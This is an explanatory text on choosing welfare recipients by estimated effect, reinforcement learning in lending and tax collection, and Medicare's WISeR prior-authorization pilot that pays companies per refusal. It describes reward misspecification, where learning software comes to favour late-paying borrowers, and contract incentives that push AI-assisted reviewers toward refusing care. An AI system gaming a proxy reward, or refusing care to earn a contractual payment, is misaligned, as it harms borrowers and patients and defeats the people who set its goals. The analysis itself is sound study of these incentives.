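A credit score, a welfare office's risk score and the hospital's cost score each predict something about a person, but none estimates what the loan, the check or the extra nursing would change for that person. The poorest households may not gain the most from a grant, though anti-poverty programmes usually assume they will, just as the hospital assumed that the sickest patients would gain the most. A family in which nobody can work might spend a grant on food and be as poor as before a year later, while a slightly better-off neighbour might use the same money to open a shop. Since the early 2000s, economists have developed methods for choosing recipients by how much they would gain.

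### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

The *effect* of a grant on a household is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is what the household would consume with the grant and Y(0) is what it would consume without it, but nobody can observe both for the same household. A lender that approves Ben will eventually learn whether he repays, but an aid agency that pays a family will never learn what it would have consumed without the money.

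Comparing recipients with everyone else reveals little about how much a grant helps, because agencies don't choose recipients at random. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely than others to return to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model's scores might have stopped giving them that care.

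A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a lottery decides who gets the grant, recipients and non-recipients are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the grant's average effect. The same comparison works within a subgroup, such as households with more than five members, if the trial includes enough of them.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for estimating a grant's effect. Every kind of person must have some chance of receiving the grant and some chance of being refused, and one person's grant must not change another person's outcome. Without a lottery, the recorded facts must also account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Lenders make the same assumption when they treat labels as missing at random.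 A lottery satisfies the first and last conditions, but grants can still affect neighbours, for example when recipients spend the money in local shops.

Researchers often use a *causal forest*, a relative of the random forest, to find out who gains most from a grant. Its trees split people into groups that differ most in the estimated effect of the grant, rather than in the outcome itself. Each estimate is still an average for people who share certain recorded features, as Ana's 11% was.

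### What makes one rule better than another

With estimates of effects, an agency can compare decision rules directly. The *value* of a rule is the average weighted benefit it produces:

value = average of [ s × w × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ]

Here s is 1 if the rule selects a person and 0 otherwise, and w is that person's *welfare weight*, or how much a unit of benefit to them counts.

Suppose a trial included 1,000 households and a lottery gave half of them a grant. One rule selects the 400 households with the fewest assets. Among them, the 200 that won the lottery consume 1.20 on average and the other 200 consume 1.00, so the effect is 0.20. With equal weights, the rule's value is 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. Another rule selects the 400 largest households, where the averages are 1.65 and 1.35, so its value is 0.12. The researchers can evaluate both rules even though nobody has used either to allocate grants.

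Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov showed in *Who Should Be Treated?* (2018) how to search experimental data for the rule with the highest value. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager did the same for non-experimental data in *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (2021). A search through many rules tends to favour one that did well by luck, so researchers usually test the chosen rule on households left out of the search.

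The weights have to come from somewhere else. Suppose an agency has one grant left and two households to choose from:

| | Household A | Household B | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption without the grant | 1.00 | 1.50 | A, if the poorer household comes first |
| Gain from the grant | 0.30 | 0.60 | B, if the larger gain comes first |
| Increase in ln(consumption) | 0.26 | 0.34 | B |
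| Increase in −1/consumption | 0.23 | 0.19 | A |

The last two rows use common formulas for welfare, and both give more weight to an extra unit of consumption in a poorer household. B gains twice as much as A, so A should come first only if an extra unit is worth more than about twice as much to A. An extra unit is initially worth 1.5 times as much to A under the logarithm, and 2.25 times as much under minus one over consumption. A larger trial would give better estimates of the two gains, but it could not show which weight is right.

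Some programmes have the narrower aim of lifting people above a poverty line. They commonly use a *proxy means test*, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from facts such as its size and assets, and pay every household whose predicted consumption is below a cutoff. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, instead proposes training the payment rule with a loss function that reflects the goal of reducing poverty.

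The difference matters when similar households vary a lot in how much they live on. Suppose everyone in one type of household lives on $2.30 a day, while in another type half live on $1.50 and half on $3.50. The proxy means test ranks the first type as poorer, because its average is $2.30 and the second type's is $2.50. But if the poverty line is $2.15, nobody in the first type is below it and half the people in the second type are.

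### Poverty and gain in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured how much choosing the poorest households conflicts with choosing those that gain most. They studied Siaya, a largely rural county in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave grants to households with thatched roofs instead of metal ones. Each household received about $1,000 in three payments, or three-quarters of what an average household spends in a year. A lottery decided which of 653 villages took part.

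The researchers used 4,749 eligible households and 16 features of the kind that proxy means tests rely on. For each household, they predicted consumption per person without the grant and the gain in total household consumption from it, both averaged over nearly two years. Each prediction came from a model trained on other households. They then compared the half of the sample with the lowest predicted consumption to the half with the largest predicted gains. (The two halves overlap, and the second row of the table follows from their reported differences.)

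| | Poorest half | Half with the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant, compared with the average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Effect of the grant on consumption, compared with the average effect | about 20% smaller | about 31% larger |

Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains from the grant. Larger households were less poor per person and also gained more, perhaps because they could spare somebody to try a risky but profitable venture. The conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most was weaker when gains were measured by assets or income. On an index of food security, which covers problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half with the largest predicted gains.

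Haushofer and colleagues weighed poverty against gain using a welfare formula with an adjustable preference for the poor. The strength of that preference can be expressed as the value a planner would put on a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The flip is worth $50 to a planner who values every dollar equally, and less to one who gives priority to poorer people. For consumption, selecting the poorest half was better than selecting by gain only when the flip was worth about $36 or less. Even at $33, the strongest preference they tried, between 41% and 64% of the best recipients were outside the poorest half, depending on the outcome. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

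That conclusion may be too strong. Under logarithmic welfare, the value of a small gain is proportional to the gain divided by consumption. For the averages in the table, this gives 0.80 / 0.69, or 1.16, for the poorest half and 1.31 / 1.25, or 1.05, for the other half. The poorest half is slightly ahead, even though logarithmic welfare is a standard assumption and hardly an extreme one. This check is rough because averages leave out differences within each half, but it suggests the choice between the two groups is fairly close.

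Choosing by gain would also often pass over widows' households and those with few working-age adults, because they tended to gain less. Haushofer and colleagues warn that this could deepen existing inequalities, which the formula doesn't take into account, and suggest that such households may need longer or different help. The estimates are also easy to get wrong. When the researchers repeated the exercise with ordinary regression, the predicted gain for the selected group was more than double the actual gain.

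In other programmes, effects may not differ enough between recipients to justify targeting. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) reports a trial in Rwanda that compared cash with a child nutrition programme. A causal forest identified groups that did better with one or the other, but the groups for one outcome were largely unrelated to those for another. Giving each household the better option would therefore have brought only modest gains on broad measures of welfare.

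### The weights implied by a Mexican programme

An agency that never writes down welfare weights still acts as if it had some. Suppose it gives equal priority to two households, one of which would gain 20 from the grant and the other 15. Its choice is consistent with valuing each unit of the first household's gain at 0.75 units of the second's.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, used this reasoning to work out the weights implied by PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) on conditions such as regular school attendance and visits to the doctor. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score. A lottery decided which of 506 villages joined first, so the researchers could estimate the programme's effects on consumption, children's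 sick days and missed school. They used a causal forest to estimate these effects for 6,642 households with young and school-age children, then looked for the weights that best reproduced the official ranking.

The official ranking implies that a benefit to an indigenous household counted for 11.7% less than the same benefit to a non-indigenous one, even though indigenous households ranked 47% higher than otherwise similar households. They gained more from the programme, and would have ranked far higher still if benefits to all households had been weighted equally. Each extra household member raised the implied weight by 5.7%, and a head of household with a high school education lowered it by about a third.

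Mexican officials built the score to predict whether a household was poor, so the lower weight on indigenous families could be a by-product of that choice rather than a sign that officials valued them less. Björkegren and colleagues also note that policymakers may have wrong beliefs about a programme's effects. The method gives no value to any outcome it leaves out, so an unmeasured benefit could distort the weights.

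The same model can show the effects of other priorities. If officials had valued only school attendance, the best ranking would have favoured smaller and richer families and cut missed school days from 0.168 to 0.140 per child per month. If they had valued only health, it would have cut sick days from 0.637 to 0.567. Weighting all households equally would have raised average consumption by about 2% but given the poorest families less priority.

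In 2021 the researchers asked 315 Mexican residents about their own priorities. Their weights for different kinds of household were broadly similar to those implied by the official ranking, but the residents valued preventing a child's sick day at about a third of a day's consumption. The best estimate of the value implied by the ranking was slightly below zero. That estimate is imprecise, and the negative value more likely reflects a score that ignored health than a deliberate judgment about it.

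### Is prediction the right tool?

Choosing recipients by effect answers one of the objections that Wang and colleagues raise to decisions based on predictions of people's futures. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and examined eight in detail, including Upstart's loan model and the hospital cost software. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight.

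Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city. Such systems have had mixed results. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. But a study of Wisconsin's warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect.

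Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that for many decisions a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and its benefit is obvious. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this. Tax audits seem to come close, since the tax a person has underpaid is roughly what an audit would recover. Grants are less like the umbrella case, because you can't tell from a household's poverty what it would do with the money.

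Estimating effects leaves most of the other objections in place, and makes some of them harder to meet:

- The estimates come from one place and time. A pattern from Siaya may not hold in a city or during a drought.
- Individual lives are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. Effects are harder still, because the data never include the effect on any one person.
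- People who learn what the system rewards may change their behaviour to qualify.
- Applicants need a way to contest a refusal. It is difficult enough to dispute a claim about one's income, and probably harder to dispute an estimate of how little one would gain from a grant.

Collecting the evidence can also take years. Wang and colleagues point out that a lender testing the effect of its loans would have to wait to see whether borrowers default. And staff may not use the results. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot in which some caseworkers received a tool that recommended the training or job scheme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it.

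The main reply to these criticisms is that people have the same faults. Wang and colleagues themselves write that officials are inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and don't have to say what they are trying to achieve. Agencies rarely test their hand-written rules, which also sort people into crude categories. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too.

Wang and colleagues answer that agencies have more options than this. A simple formula that staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning, and an agency can test a hand-written rule too. A published rule also lets people plan. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but families no longer know when a child will be able to drive, and some move to richer neighbourhoods to improve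 their child's score.

In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that the systems do no harm. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say instead that the systems "fail on [their] own terms". Asking developers for evidence is reasonable, but an agency should have to produce the same evidence for whatever it would use instead.

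### Better rankings or more places

An agency can also help more people by making more grants. Suppose a housing programme has 100 places, and half of the households its model selects would otherwise become homeless. If better data raised that share to 55%, the programme would prevent five more households from becoming homeless. The agency could achieve the same result by adding 12 or 13 places, if 40% of the next households on the model's list would otherwise become homeless. The better choice depends on whether the data or the extra places cost less.

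Even a perfect model would leave half of the 200 households without help, because there are only 100 places. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that agencies often use predictions to ration a service when providing more of it might achieve more. They add that such models can lend legitimacy to cuts that keep the service scarce.

Finding the right recipients also uses money that could have gone to them. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared proxy means tests, selection by the community, and algorithms that use phone data. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but the phone-based method was more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. If a survey costs $3 per household, screening 100,000 households takes 30% of a $1 million budget but only 1.5% of a $20 million one. Aiken and colleagues estimate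 that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. All three methods identify poor households, so choosing recipients by how much they would gain would also require a trial.

Scarcity also affects how unequal a ranking seems to the people in it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict ranking, which serves everyone in one category before starting on the next, with a system that reserves a fixed share of places for each category. They argue that officials tend to look at the difference between two groups' chances, while applicants experience the ratio. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get a place, the difference is 39 percentage points and the first group's chances are 40 times as high. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the difference stays the same, but the ratio falls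 to about 20.

They illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city, in a hypothetical scheme that houses families before single adults. With enough homes for 5% of people in the shelters, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get one, because a larger share of refugees are in families. A refugee's chance is about 26% higher, although the scheme doesn't use refugee status. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would reduce the difference to 13%.

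Moon and Guha warn that strict ranking can produce "explosive" disparities when resources are scarce. In their example, however, the ratio stays the same while only families are getting homes, and it becomes extreme only when one group is almost absent from the top category. Single adults are in that position, since with so few homes a strict ranking gives them no chance. Reserved shares give them some chance, but each home a single adult gets is one a family doesn't. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much each would gain from a home, which neither scheme estimates.

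## Rewards that shape decisions, in software and in contracts

A system that uses *reinforcement learning* makes real decisions from the first day and learns from them as it goes, whereas an agency that runs a trial learns first and decides later. After each decision, the system receives a number, called a reward, and adjusts its rule to make later rewards larger. This method does not require anyone to label past cases, but someone has to assign a number to every possible result. Those numbers serve much the same purpose as welfare weights.

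### One applicant, one decision, one number

The simplest version is the *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces a row of them can find out which pays best only by putting money in. The context is whatever the software knows before it decides, such as an applicant's features. For the invented lender, each round has four steps:

1. The software reads the applicant's features.
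2. It approves or refuses, usually choosing the decision with the higher estimated reward.
3. It receives a reward: 1,000 for a loan that the borrower repays, −5,000 for a default and 0 for a refusal.
4. It updates its estimate for that decision and that kind of applicant.

The simplest update keeps a running average. If n counts the decisions of this kind so far, including the latest one, then

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / n

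If nine loans to people like Ana earned an average of 100, a tenth loan, made to Ana, raises the estimate to 190 if she repays and lowers it to −410 if she defaults. When the system uses many features, a regression or a neural network usually produces the estimates, so one borrower's outcome also changes the estimates for similar people.

This looks much like the training step for logistic regression, but the software gets less information. A label is the right answer for a past case, while a reward is only a score for the decision the software made. If it refuses Ben, it receives 0 whether or not he would have repaid.

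### A group that gets no second chance

Suppose the lender begins to take applications from freelancers, 10% of whom would default. A loan to a freelancer would earn 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or 400 on average, but the software doesn't know this yet. Two of its first ten loans to freelancers happen to go bad. The average reward is then

(8 × 1,000 − 2 × 5,000) / 10 = −200

A refusal brings 0, so the software refuses the eleventh freelancer and every one after that. Refusals provide no information about freelancers, so the −200 never changes.

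Bad luck like this is fairly common, since at least two loans in ten default about 26% of the time when the true default rate is 10%. Good luck does less lasting harm. If the software overrates a group, it keeps lending to that group, and the defaults lower its estimate. A system that always makes the decision that looks best therefore tends to correct its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals.

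The lender can break the deadlock through exploration, for example by approving a random 5% of the applicants whom the software would otherwise refuse. If the first three freelancers to get such a loan all repay, the average over 13 loans rises to about 77, and the software starts lending to freelancers again. The chance of three repayments in a row is 73%, and if one of the three defaults, the correction takes longer. Every new loan then adds an outcome, and the estimate moves toward 400. Refusing all 1,000 freelancers who apply each year would have cost the lender about 400,000 annually. Unlike reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes, exploration collects them.

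Random exploration is wasteful because it keeps testing groups that the lender already knows well. A common alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. After ten loans to freelancers, the standard error of the average reward is about 760. Adding it to the estimate of −200 gives 560, so the software keeps lending. If 30 of 100 loans had gone bad, the average would be −800 and the standard error about 275. The sum would be −525, and the software would stop. With this method, the software keeps lending to small or new groups until the evidence against them is reasonably strong.

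The lender loses money on exploratory loans that fail. If 30% of freelancers were going to default, 50 such loans would cost it about 40,000. The 15 or so borrowers who defaulted would also face late fees, calls from debt collectors and damaged credit records. When Monedo approved loans at random, two-thirds of them went bad. In a welfare office, exploration means checking people who look honest, so most of the burden falls on claimants who did nothing wrong. Without exploration, the lender refuses freelancers who would have repaid, and no record shows who they are.

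### Tests on lending decisions and tax audits

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, a 2020 paper by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, showed that a lender who keeps retraining a model on its own approvals, and keeps applying a strict cutoff to the scores, can fail to reach the best rule however many loans it makes. Their alternative gives every applicant some chance of approval and learns those chances directly from the rewards. To correct for the uneven chances, it divides each outcome by the probability of approval, so a loan that had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times. In experiments with artificial data and the COMPAS records, this did better on both usefulness and fairness than learning to predict outcomes first and then making decisions from the predictions. The experiments did not involve any lender's customers. The method can also give different answers to two applicants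 with the same record, which would be awkward for a lender using it.

Tax authorities have a second reason to explore. The IRS audits returns to find unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax the whole country fails to pay. Peter Henderson and colleagues, working with the agency, treated the two tasks as a single bandit problem in which software picks a batch of returns to audit each year.

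Suppose a tax office can audit 300 of 10,000 tax returns. A thousand look suspicious and hide an average of $2,000 each, and the other 9,000 hide an average of $100 each. If the office audits only suspicious returns, it finds $600,000 and learns nothing about the other 9,000. If it moves 30 of the audits to randomly chosen ordinary returns, it finds $543,000. Each of those 30 audits represents 300 ordinary returns, so the office can also estimate that the ordinary returns hide about $900,000 in total, though an estimate from 30 audits is very rough.

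Henderson and colleagues proposed a more gradual method. It sorts tax returns by predicted underpayment and gives each one a known chance of an audit, which is higher for returns predicted to yield more. In tests on past audits, it found about as much unpaid tax as the methods they compared it with, and still gave an unbiased estimate of the total. Exploration therefore gave up little revenue, but this may not hold for loans, where one bad loan loses as much as five good ones earn.

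### Rewards that arrive late

In a bandit problem, each decision stands alone. Debt collection does not work like that, because a letter sent today changes what a phone call can achieve next month. The system then needs to maximise a sum of rewards over time:

total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 two years from now counts as 81.

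A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the eventual total for every action in every situation. After each action it moves the estimate toward

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation)

Suppose a letter to a debtor costs 5 and brings in nothing by itself, but a phone call to someone who has received a letter is worth 200. With γ at 0.9, the target for sending the letter is −5 + 0.9 × 200, or 175. If the old estimate was 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 17.5, and repeated updates move it toward 175. Software that counted only the immediate reward would score the letter at −5 and send none.

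New York State has used a system based on this idea to collect overdue taxes. Naoki Abe and colleagues described it in 2010 in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. From past cases, the software learned how much money each action, such as a phone call or a seizure of wages, eventually brought in from taxpayers in different situations. It then recommended actions within limits set by the law and by the number of staff. A later account of the project reported that collections from delinquent taxpayers rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources, compared with a usual increase of 2% to 4%. The economy was coming out of a recession, however, which may explain part of the increase. Because the reward was money collected, such a system does not distinguish a seizure that leaves a family unable to pay its rent from one that the family can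 easily afford, unless its designers add a rule or a penalty for the harm.

In consumer credit, researchers have mostly tested these methods on old records and simulations. Sherly Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) used data from a Latin American app company to train software to decide whether to raise customers' credit card limits or leave them unchanged. They rewarded it for expected profit, which balanced revenue against the money the lender must set aside for bad debts. The software beat the other strategies they tried, but they simulated customers' reactions from past behaviour, and real customers may react differently.

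### When late fees count as success

Repayment takes a long time, so a lender is tempted to reward something it can measure sooner. Suppose the lender sets the reward to the interest and fees it collects in the first year of a three-year loan. A borrower who pays on time brings in 300 in interest a year. A borrower who often pays late brings in the same interest plus 240 in fees, but may default at the start of the second year, which would cost the lender 2,400. The table leaves out discounting.

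| | Prompt payer | Late payer, 25% risk of default | Late payer, 10% risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the first year | 300 | 540 | 540 |
| Expected profit over three years | 900 | 750 | 1,272 |
| The same, minus all late fees | 900 | 150 | 600 |

With the first-year reward, the software learns to prefer people who pay late but do not default within the year, even though nobody at the lender asked for such customers. This happens because nothing these people do in the first year lowers the reward.

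A longer horizon fixes one of these cases. Over three years, the riskier late payer earns the lender less than the prompt payer, so the preference reverses. Heavy discounting can undo this reversal. At γ = 0.5, the late payer is worth about 544 and the prompt payer 525. The longer horizon also makes the other late payer look even better, which is correct because that borrower really is more profitable. A lender that doesn't want to rely on late fees has a goal other than profit and has to put that goal into the reward.

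It can do so with a penalty. Subtracting the fees, as in the last row, puts the prompt payer ahead of both late payers. A smaller penalty of 100 a year would leave the safer late payer at 992, still ahead of the prompt payer. The software will incur a penalty whenever the fees are worth more.

Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint cannot be outweighed by extra profit. The lender might require that no more than 5% of approved borrowers incur a late fee, and have the software find the most profitable rule that meets this limit. New York's tax collection system treated legal limits as constraints. Penalties would have been a strange choice there, because they would let collectors break the law whenever the gain was large enough. But a constraint only prevents the harm it is written to cover. If the lender limits late fees but also charges for overdrafts, the software may favour people who overdraw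 their accounts. The limit also applies to predicted behaviour, so it can be exceeded in practice if the predictions are wrong. A longer horizon with a few constraints seems the safest choice for a lender, with penalties used only for harms it is willing to trade against money.

### A contract that pays for refusals

Organisations also set rewards for each other. Since January 2026, the American government has paid technology companies according to the medical treatments they refuse. The traditional version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, rarely asks doctors to get approval before treating a patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

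Each state has one company, which CMS encourages to use AI in its reviews. The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the covered treatments in 2024. Doctors may skip the request, but then the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

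CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a company earns when it refuses a request:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare recently spent, on average, on a visit that included the treatment, leaving out the patient's own share. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company deserves no credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores for accuracy and timeliness. With invented benchmarks and a discount of 8%, the formula gives:

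| | Back injection | Nerve stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| After the discount | $920 | $15,640 |
| Payment with a good quality score | $230 | $3,910 |
| Payment with the worst quality score | $207 | $3,519 |

The second benchmark is realistic, as KFF puts the average price of stimulator services in 2024 at $17,200. (Some press reports put the companies' share at up to 20%, but the figure in the guide is 25%.) The company earns nothing from an approval but still has to pay for the review.

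### How well the safeguards work

CMS has tried to keep companies from refusing everything. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the main safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- CMS audits decisions against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and can withhold payments from a company or remove it from the pilot.
- A company receives one payment per patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and bears the cost of each new review.
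- It loses the payment if a later appeal succeeds.

According to the guide, the payment also lapses if the company approves a resubmission within 120 days. Doctors who have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved can become exempt from review, and a company can't earn anything by refusing their requests.

These rules reduce the incentive but leave much of it in place. If a refused injection has a 30% chance of later approval, the refusal is still worth 0.7 × $230, or $161, before the cost of any further review. The quality multiplier is also weak. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that falls from the best score to the worst can make up the loss with 12 more refusals for every 100. Removal from the pilot would cost it far more, so that threat probably matters more than the multiplier, provided the companies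 believe that CMS would carry it out.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim, but a claim exists only once the doctor has provided the treatment, so a patient who goes without the injection because of the refusal has nothing to appeal. The doctor can resubmit the request and ask to speak to a clinician at the company, but this takes time. The company therefore risks least by refusing requests from doctors who give up easily. If small practices give up more often than large hospitals, the payment rule gives the company an unwritten incentive to refuse the small practices' patients.

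### Refusals, delays and warning letters

There are no complete figures on refusals. In June 2026, members of Congress asked CMS for the numbers of approved and refused requests and the share of refusals overturned (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained by suing CMS.

EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. But *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 refusals by two companies, apparently from the same records. Until CMS publishes a full count, neither total is safe to rely on.

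Private insurers refused between 2% and 25% of requests in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). If EFF has read the records correctly, Virtix's refusal rate was well above that range. But CMS picked these treatments because it suspected waste, and a reviewer with no financial interest might also refuse many of the requests.

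The complaints are at least as much about delay. CMS wanted answers within three days, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned the "denial patterns" of Virtix, in Washington, and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose website for requests was still not working. Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed the main problems.

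Hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. A report by the Office of Sen. Cantwell quotes a health system there whose physicians were shocked to see care they had given for years refused without explanation. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anybody lost care they needed. The letters do show that CMS was watching, and that some basic failures were discovered only because doctors complained.

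The pilot's future is uncertain. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but a month later, in July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11.

### The contract and the software

The payment formula rewards the company, but that reward may play no part in training the software, so the formula does not show that the companies trained their software to refuse. A company could train a model on clinicians' past decisions to predict whether a request meets Medicare's coverage rules, without using the contract at all. It could also use software that only checks whether the paperwork is complete. According to EFF's page on the lawsuit, little is known about how the algorithms work or what data they learned from.

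About a month before the launch, however, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Innovaccer earns nothing from approvals, so this suggests that it cared about more than the formula. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* cites an unnamed engineer who claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part in them. This conflicts with CMS's description of the process, and a single anonymous account cannot settle which is right.

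The contract can still influence decisions without changing the model's weights. Managers choose the cutoff at which a request goes to a clinician, how many minutes the clinician has, and whether an unclear record counts for or against the patient. Each of these choices can raise refusals. Reading the code would not reveal this effect, but comparing refusal rates might. If pay affects decisions, companies are likely to refuse doubtful requests for $17,000 stimulators more often than equally doubtful requests for $1,000 injections. A better test would be for CMS to send a random share of requests to reviewers who receive a flat fee and see whether they refuse fewer. CMS already pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so this test would require few new arrangements.

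### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the targeted treatments in the six states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Back injections fell by 15% and the other targeted treatments by about 20% relative to the other states, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, and the effect on the other treatments only from 21% to 18%.

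As a check, the study also measured the use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but then left out. It did not change significantly, which suggests that the pilot caused the declines. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that raw use of these treatments fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere. That gap of about 7% may be chance, but it could also mean that something other than the pilot caused a small part of the declines. Levin-Scherz also writes that the records include patients outside Medicare, while the University of Minnesota describes them as traditional Medicare patients. If the data do include other patients, the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than the study's estimate.

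The decline combines refusals, delays and requests that doctors never made. The companies earn money only from refusals, so they earn nothing when a doctor decides not to make a request, even if discouraging hopeless requests is the cheapest way to save money. Barnett, a physician, suggests in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly, and that the extra work may end up changing little about who gets care.

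Neprash says that the study cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. When a refused patient goes untreated, nobody learns whether the injection would have helped, which is the same problem the lender had with the freelancers. CMS could pay for a random sample of the refused treatments and follow those patients alongside the approved ones. Some of the money would go on useless procedures, and a few patients might suffer complications. A cheaper first step would be to have independent clinicians judge a random sample of refusals, without knowing what the company decided, and to publish how often they disagree with the company.

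## Language models that decide from written instructions, from 2022

A lender can get a decision from a language model without training a model itself. Someone pastes in an application, asks whether to approve it and reads the answer. The lender needs no past cases, labels or cutoff, and the same model can sort complaints or grant proposals. This became practical for ordinary offices in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decisions still depend on criteria, which come from training text written by strangers, the preferences of people who compared the model's answers, and the exact wording of the question.

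Few lenders leave the whole decision to a language model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that language models are usually worse than established methods at predicting default from tabular data. The advantage of language models is that they can also read letters, statements and other documents.

### From predicted words to an approved loan

A language model is a very large neural network that learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next *token*, which may be only part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training uses the log loss again. If a text reads "the applicant had too much debt" and the model gives "debt" a probability of 60%, the loss for that word is 0.51. At 5%, the loss would be 3.0. The model learns about credit from whatever people have written about it, and the training includes no systematic record of who repaid.

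A model with only this training is poor at deciding loan applications. Tripathy and Buckmann asked such a version of Google's Gemma 3 to answer A for approval or B for refusal, and it approved every applicant, however risky. They suspect this happened because the letter A appears more often than B in the training text.

Developers therefore continue the training with human judgements. In the standard method, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, the model writes several answers to the same request and a person ranks them. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a number, r, and turns the difference between two answers into a probability:

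P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

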